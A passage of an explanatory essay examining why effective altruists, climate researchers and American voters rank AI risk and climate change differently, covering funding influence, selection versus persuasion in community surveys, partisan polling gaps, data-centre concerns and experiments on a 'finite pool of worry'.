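One reader of the 2022 survey results applied this critique to effective altruism itself, noting that Open Philanthropy supplied 72% of the money for building up the movement and that most of this money went to longtermist work. The reader was therefore not surprised that longtermist causes had so many supporters. Moss was unsure how much influence money has, but he guessed that much of the push towards longtermist causes comes from the movement's most prominent people, partly independently of their budgets.

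People's beliefs can also influence what gets funded. A foundation whose staff are already convinced that AI is dangerous will fund AI safety, and the people it hires will mostly agree with them.

The collapse of FTX provides a rough test of funding's influence. The founder of this cryptocurrency exchange had committed large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes, and that money was lost when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. If funding largely determined the ranking, effective altruists should have rated AI risk lower afterward, but they rated it higher in 2024 than in 2022. The test is rough because Open Philanthropy kept giving and ChatGPT came out in the same month that FTX failed.

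Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the AI safety community develops and spreads its ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that community-building and research reinforce each other. Their paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, discovers the forums, takes a job building language models, and then realises how much one community has influenced the major decisions in her life. Selection came before this influence, because she had gone looking for people who shared her worries about technology.

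*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Ahmed et al., 2026) found that the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming an intellectual monoculture. It proposes a code of practice that would make the community's claims easier for outsiders to check. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a gentler criticism, that researchers who built their own intellectual community outside universities avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

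These accounts explain how a belief could spread without much challenge. They don't show that the belief is wrong, or that members would think differently if they had never joined. An ethnographer would probably find jargon, close friendships and deference to famous names among glaciologists too.

Cremer's forum post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* makes the most direct claim about pressure. More than 20 people reviewed drafts of the paper that the post discusses. Cremer writes that some of them, often senior scholars, tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. According to Cremer, the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. Cremer also reports that other members of the movement thanked the two authors privately and asked not to be named.

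Funders replied in the same discussion. MacAskill wrote that he was excited to fund serious criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Someone replying on behalf of Open Philanthropy said that whoever had predicted it would be angry did not speak for it, and the head of EA Funds, another grant-maker, also offered to pay for critiques. One reader thought the reviews were hostile for a simpler reason, that the paper attempted too much and often made claims without arguing for them.

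Cremer doesn't know whether the reviewers' fears were justified, and the funders' assurances don't settle it, because a funder can sincerely welcome criticism and still find applicants who share its outlook more convincing. Even groundless fears could affect the ranking. If researchers who would put climate change higher keep quiet, newcomers will think the field agrees more than it does.

### Employers on every side

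An AI safety researcher whose salary depends on the danger being real has a reason to believe in it. In Severin Field's survey, safety researchers held much stronger views than other AI experts. But people who consider AI harmless have little reason to become safety researchers, so we would see the same gap even if the job changed nobody's mind.

Careers, grants and colleagues may also influence how climate researchers rank the two risks. A professor of atmospheric science who said AI was more urgent might find it harder to recruit students or renew a grant, and someone who has spent thirty years studying ice sheets won't easily conclude that another subject matters more. Work on climate change also employs far more people than AI safety does. Nobody seems to have studied how these incentives affect what climate researchers think of AI risk.

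People who build AI have a different interest, because those who took catastrophic risk seriously might have to ask themselves whether to resign. The editors of the journal issue that included Ahmed's study wrote that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the consolidation of power*. If they are right, this pressure could discourage warnings about AI as easily as it encourages them.

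Funders can reduce some of these conflicts. According to the funding platform Manifund, Coefficient Giving has arranged for equity from certain investments to go to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its AI policy funding stays independent of financial interest in the companies affected. This addresses the funder's own stake in these companies, but not the conflict of interest for grantees who want another grant.

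Someone's incentives are also a poor guide to whether they are right. Oncologists earn their living from cancer, but they know more about tumours than most people do. Since each side can point to the other's pay, better evidence would come from people who changed jobs or communities, including what they believed before the change.

### Joining, switching and leaving

In the 2019 survey, 42% of respondents said they now prioritised a different cause from the one they favoured when they first got involved. Of those who named their old cause, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 11% from climate change. Just over half of all those who switched now favoured the long-term future.

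In the same survey, 55% of the people who chose the long-term future as their single cause had switched causes since joining the movement. Influence could therefore account for a little over half of this group, and selection for the rest. This is a rough estimate because it depends on people remembering what they used to think, and some of those who switched may have been responding to news about AI rather than to the movement.

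Many people say that a particular cause drew them to the movement. In a follow-up survey in the winter of 2023–24, 32% of respondents thought they probably wouldn't have joined if the movement had not been significantly engaged with the causes that most interested them at the time, while 57% thought they probably would have. Selection may continue after people join. In 2019, leaders of the movement wanted a larger share of resources for AI than ordinary members later did. One reader said that the organisers of the leaders' meeting had historically not invited people who promote global health.

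Departures can produce the same pattern even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 50 people who favour AI and 50 who favour climate change join a local group. Over five years, 10 of the first 50 leave, and 30 of the others leave because they are tired of hearing about AI. The share who favour AI rises from 50% to 67%, and a survey of the remaining 60 would suggest that long membership had changed people's minds. Something like this does happen. In 2019, disagreement over causes was the second most common reason respondents gave for losing interest in the movement.

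To rule out this explanation, researchers have to follow the same individuals over time. Hurford and Barnett's *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time?* (2017) matched 184 people who had taken both the 2015 and 2017 surveys. Of these, 36 raised AI to a top or near-top priority and 7 demoted it, while support for prioritising global poverty fell slightly. The shift towards AI in this group came from people changing their minds while they were in the movement.

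This is the best evidence for influence, but it has three gaps. It leaves out people who left between the surveys. There was no comparison group outside the movement, and AI was advancing quickly at the time, with a program beating one of the world's best Go players in 2016. The discussion of the results covers poverty, AI, animal welfare and politics but not climate change, so we don't know whether AI gained at its expense.

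A better study would start before people join. Researchers could ask applicants to an introductory course on effective altruism how likely they think a catastrophe is from AI and from climate change, and which of the two should come first. They could repeat the questions every year, including to those who drop out. If the course had more applicants than places, its organisers could offer the places by lottery, and the people who missed out would make a fair comparison group.

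Selection would show up as a preference for AI in the first survey. If the community influences people, those who won a place would move further towards AI than those who didn't. If people raised their estimate of the risk from AI first and changed their ranking a year later, the community would be influencing them at least partly through argument and evidence. If they changed their ranking first, they may have adopted their friends' priorities and found reasons afterwards.

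No study like this seems to exist for effective altruists or climate scientists. In climate science, researchers could ask doctoral students about AI risk in their first week and again when they graduate.

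## Do political identity and rivalry between camps explain the split?

People can also take their views from groups they never formally joined, such as a political party. If party explains whether people put AI risk or climate change first, Americans who vote differently should rank the two differently, and they should judge a warning partly by who gives it. Polls offer some evidence about the first prediction, but hardly anyone has tested the second.

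### The party gap on each danger

The gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change is very wide. In July 2026 the University of Chicago's energy institute and the AP-NORC Center, a polling centre part-run by the Associated Press, surveyed 3,424 American adults. Labow (2026) reports in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* that 92% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans believe climate change is happening, while 68% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans believe human activity is the main cause.

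On AI the gap depends on the question. In September 2026 the research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults, on behalf of the news site Politico, about the risk that AI will destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters said AI would almost certainly do so. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, concluded that both sides have the same fear. The liberal site Talking Points Memo agreed that the parties differ little, in *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*

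Harris and Trump voters differed more in their other answers to that poll. A further 26% of Harris voters saw a significant risk, compared with 17% of Trump voters, while 29% of Harris voters and 27% of Trump voters saw a moderate one. Altogether, 72% of Harris voters and 61% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. More Harris voters also wanted to pause AI development (58%, against 44% of Trump voters). In groups of this size, a gap of about five points could be sampling error, but the larger gaps here are probably real.

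Two YouGov polls from the following week seem to conflict. In the first, of 2,051 adults, views on AI didn't closely follow party or age, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). People who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. In the second, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). CBS was summarising a whole questionnaire, so a wide party gap on one question could still fit its description. Respondents who called the risks "very serious" could also have meant anything from unemployment to extinction.

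In an October Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| View | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change is happening | 92% | 55% | 37 | Labow |
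| Human activity is its main cause | 68% | 34% | 34 | Labow |
| AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 | YouGov |
| High risk of human extinction from AI | 40% | 24% | 16 | The Pulse of NH |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% | 61% | 11 | The Blaze |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 0 | The Blaze |

Party matters less for AI than for climate change in all these rows, but the comparison is loose because the climate questions are about whether the problem exists and what causes it. Someone can accept both points without being especially afraid.

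The partisan gap also varies with the kind of harm. In the Ipsos poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality, a gap nearly twice as large as the one on extinction. The parties disagreed about inequality long before chatbots became widely known, so some people may be applying an old opinion to a new subject. In a Fox News poll of December 2025, more than four in ten voters in each party expected AI to widen the income gap, so Republicans may expect much the same effect as Democrats but be less inclined to call it a risk.

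### A recent change among liberals

Democrats and Republicans used to agree about the risk of extinction from AI. In July 2023, three in four people in each party thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Nearly all of the new gap is therefore due to liberals becoming more concerned.

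Most of the partisan gap over AI seems to have opened within the past year or so. In late 2024, Democrats were more confident than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest (56% versus 45%), according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). In June 2025, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*.

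As late as June 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). In an AP-NORC poll reported in October, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The pollsters worded the question differently, so Republicans may have changed their minds less than the figures suggest.

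President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposes slowing its development, while Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence. Voters could be following them. Perhaps the alarming news of 2026 would have worried everyone if Trump hadn't reassured conservatives, or perhaps liberals became more suspicious of AI because a president they dislike was promoting it. Either would be an effect of party loyalty. But liberals may also have reacted to the news itself, because they were already more inclined to believe that an industry needs regulating. Polls of different people at different times can't separate these explanations.

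Political loyalty only partly explains people's views on AI. Trump strongly supports building data centres, the large computing sites that AI depends on. In the Ipsos poll, 53% of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement supported building more of them, compared with 30% of all Americans. Yet 58% of Republicans opposed a new data centre in their own community. Most Republicans (54%) also thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 80% of Democrats. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) had found majorities for that view in both parties in the spring.

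Neither party is widely seen as better at handling AI yet. Of the Ipsos respondents, 26% trusted Democrats more on the issue, 19% trusted Republicans more, and 49% trusted neither.

### Ranking AI first by default

Party can change how people rank the two dangers even if it has no effect on their views of AI. For example, two hypothetical voters, Dana and Mike, might both rate their worry about AI at 6 out of 10. Dana, a Democrat, rates her worry about climate change at 8, while Mike, a Republican, rates his at 3. Dana therefore puts climate change first and Mike puts AI first, although they are equally worried about AI. A poll that asked them only about AI would show no difference between the parties.

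Mike may not think much about AI. In the July survey, 45% of Republicans did not say that climate change was happening. Any of them who sees even a modest danger from AI will probably rank AI higher, because climate change worries them so little. An AI safety campaigner who took Mike for an ally might find that he wouldn't donate, protest or change his vote.

The recent rise in liberals' worry about AI works in the opposite direction. If Dana's worry about AI rises to 7, she and Mike no longer agree about AI, but their rankings of the dangers stay the same. If it rises to 9, both put AI first. So a wider party gap on AI could make the parties' rankings more alike, as long as Democrats worry more than Republicans about both dangers.

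To find out how often any of this happens, a pollster would have to ask the same people the same question about both dangers and publish the results by party. Questions that put both dangers on a single list come close. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) let Americans choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 34% chose climate change. Comparing Democrats' and Republicans' choices on such a list would be a better test than comparing separate polls, which is all the table above allows.

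Party is a less promising explanation for the dispute between AI safety researchers and climate campaigners. It could explain their disagreement only if the two camps vote differently, and no survey seems to have compared how they vote. Few people in either camp are likely to deny that climate change is happening, so few would put AI first for Mike's reason.

### Data centres

AI's own effects on the environment link the two concerns. In the July survey, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about these effects, up from 41% a year earlier. Among people aged 18 to 29, the share rose from 38% to 60%. Only about three in ten Americans were as concerned about the environmental effects of meat production or air travel.

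Here too, Democrats account for much of the increase. About two-thirds of them, up from about half in 2025, are now highly concerned, compared with about four in ten Republicans, according to Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*. The party gap on AI was 13 points in 2025, the smallest for any industry in the survey, according to EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*. The gap is now roughly twice that.

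This makes polls about "concern over AI" harder to interpret. A Democrat who says AI's risks are very serious may be thinking partly of carbon emissions and drained reservoirs. Pollsters then count her answer as worry about AI, although the underlying worry is about the climate. They would count Naomi Klein's objection to AI, that it gives fossil fuel companies a new market, the same way.

A commentator in Talking Points Memo suggests that opposition to data centres and fear of extinction are "two distinct channels" of hostility to AI. That is plausible, because a data centre can raise someone's electricity bill whether or not AI is dangerous. But the claim is the commentator's interpretation of separate polls, and testing it would require asking the same people about both. If the two attitudes are distinct, people's views of their local data centre should be only weakly related to whether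 they fear extinction.

About six in ten Americans, including most people in both parties, support limiting the number of new data centres. Someone who worries about emissions and someone who worries about superintelligence can support the same limit without agreeing about which danger comes first. Republicans who worry about neither may support it because data centres are noisy.

### Gender, labels and technology elites

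Women seem a little more worried about AI than men are. Clearer Thinking, which runs psychological studies and makes reasoning tools, asked American adults about 16 concerns, from inequality to the suffering of AI systems. Only being a woman and being spiritual noticeably predicted overall concern, and both effects were very modest. Political alignment had no significant effect, but the data are from October 2025, according to the technical report by Travis M., so they predate the change in liberals' opinions in 2026. All the characteristics together explained 8% of the variation in concern. In the Fox News poll, women were also more likely than men to favour developing AI more slowly.

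A gender difference in worry about AI doesn't imply a difference in ranking. If women worry slightly more than men about both AI and climate change, they may still rank the two in the same order as men do. Gender would affect the ranking only if it affected one worry more than the other. Women in effective altruism rated climate change higher than men did, which hints at such an effect.

The effects of labels are harder to study. People use "doomer", usually as an insult, for someone who expects catastrophe from AI or the climate. Some people might adopt the label with pride and then defend whatever other doomers believe, while others might play down their fears to avoid it. This is speculation, because nobody seems to have measured whether the word changes what anyone thinks about either danger. A writer who says that a rival camp believes things out of tribal loyalty is usually guessing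 at its motives, and the rival camp can make the same guess about the writer's.

There is slightly more evidence about the belief that extinction warnings come from technology elites who stand to gain from them. In Politico's poll, as reported in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's article *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, about half of Americans thought that AI executives believe their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make the products seem more powerful or important.

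It is unclear how this suspicion affects anyone's ranking. A person who thinks the warnings are advertising has a reason to dismiss them. Or she may have decided first that AI is harmless, and then needed to explain why the people building it say otherwise. Distrust of technology companies can also make people more afraid of AI. At a forum in Washington in September 2026, Sanders complained that a handful of the world's richest people were making nearly all the decisions about AI, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. He wants much stricter controls. The other headline speaker was Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser on the far right.

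Because Bannon and Trump disagree about AI, researchers could use their names to test whether group loyalty affects Republicans' opinions. They could give Republicans the same short warning about AI and tell a random third that Bannon agrees with it, another third that Trump calls it a hoax, and the rest nothing more. They could do the same with a warning about climate change, using a Republican who takes it seriously. If opinions changed with the name attached, group loyalty would be influencing them, because the warning would be the same in every version. If opinions didn't change, the party gap would more likely reflect differences in values or in what people already knew.

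### A limited budget of worry

Some critics of AI safety go further and say that attention to one danger takes attention away from the other. In July 2023, Blake Richards and three other AI researchers argued in the magazine *Noema* that making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority would probably distract people from more pressing matters, including climate change. They reasoned that people and institutions have limited attention, and that people copy one another in deciding what to attend to.

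Psychologists have a similar idea called the "finite pool of worry". On this theory, a person can worry only so much, so a new threat leaves less worry for the old ones. The opposite theory, "crowding in", is that someone who comes to see that one global threat needs a strong response from governments may then see that another does too.

In *Credible Threat*, Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues (2020) tested both ideas on the coronavirus and climate change. (Ann Bostrom studies how people perceive risks and is not the philosopher Nick Bostrom.) In April 2020, they randomly assigned 3,203 American internet users to a short survey about one threat or the other. For 800 of these users, the last question listed six kinds of research that governments might fund, three for each threat, and they could tick as many as they liked.

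| Average number of research policies supported, out of three | After questions about the coronavirus | After questions about climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus research | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| Climate research | 0.61 | 1.00 |

People gave more support to research on whichever threat they had just been thinking about. The survey's topic mattered more for climate research, which got 39% less support in the coronavirus surveys than in the climate surveys. Coronavirus research got 16% less support in the climate surveys than in the coronavirus surveys. This fits the idea of a worry budget. But people who supported more coronavirus research also tended to support more climate research (a correlation of 0.41 after adjustment for political views), which fits crowding in.

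The two findings are compatible. Rich households spend more than poor ones on both food and holidays, yet a household that spends more on its holiday still has less left for food. Similarly, some people may worry more than others about every threat, even if worrying more about one threat leaves each of them less able to worry about the rest. People do seem to differ in how much they worry overall. In a 2023 YouGov survey, one American in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine of the possible causes of human extinction it listed, and 17% weren't at least somewhat concerned about any of them.

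The experiment also lacked a control group that was asked about neither threat. The coronavirus questions may have reduced support for climate research, as the worry budget predicts, or the climate questions may have increased it by reminding people of the subject, in which case nothing was crowded out. And because each person rated only one threat, Bostrom and colleagues couldn't see whether worry about one fell as worry about the other rose. In both cases they measured support for research, which people could express without giving anything up.

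*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three online experiments about AI alone, with 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias, which worried them much more throughout.

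That counts against the common complaint that talk of extinction makes the public forget what AI is already doing. It is less informative about climate change. Bias and extinction are both reasons to distrust AI, so a frightening headline about one might keep the other in mind, but a headline about AI doesn't remind people of climate change. Reading a few headlines also affects people much less than months of news, and their capacity for worry might run short only under heavier pressure.

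Neither study compares AI with climate change, and no published experiment seems to, so the best available evidence is indirect. The shares of Americans who think climate change is happening and who think people cause it have stayed stable in recent years, while worry about AI has grown. But people can worry less about climate change without doubting that it exists.

The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about an AI catastrophe, a climate catastrophe or an unrelated topic. Everyone would then rate their worry about both dangers and divide $100 between two charities. Comparison with the third group would show whether reading about AI lowers worry about the climate or merely fails to raise it. Any effect is likely to be small, so each group would need about 1,600 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard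 deviation. A second questionnaire a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

### News coverage, money and legislative time

Even if talk of AI risk doesn't make people less worried about the climate, it could still distract from climate change by taking up news coverage. A newspaper's front page has limited space, so a story about rogue AI may push out one about a heatwave. Nobody seems to have measured whether coverage of AI has displaced coverage of climate change. Any measurement would have to account for elections and wars, which displace both.

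Whether funding AI safety takes money from climate work depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. A foundation that moves a grant from clean energy to AI safety does take money from climate work. A technology investor who starts giving because he is frightened of AI might never have funded climate work. AI safety funding is also too small to reduce climate finance much overall. If AI safety receives $1 billion a year, taking all of it from climate finance would reduce climate finance by less than 0.1%. The loss could still be serious for a small field, such as research on extreme warming, that relies on the same few donors.

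Legislatures have limited time for debates and hearings, so attention to AI risk could crowd out climate change. The available evidence, however, mostly concerns competition between different worries about AI. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of publicity about the risk of human extinction, also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The order suggests that governments can address both existential risk and more immediate harms. The summit looks more like crowding out, though an international meeting has good reason to concentrate on global dangers. Neither case shows whether attention to AI affected climate legislation. Finding out would require tracking hearings and bills on AI and climate change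 over several years.

In Jain's poll, only 6% of American voters included AI among their two most important issues, so at most 6% can have dropped climate change from their top two to make room for AI.
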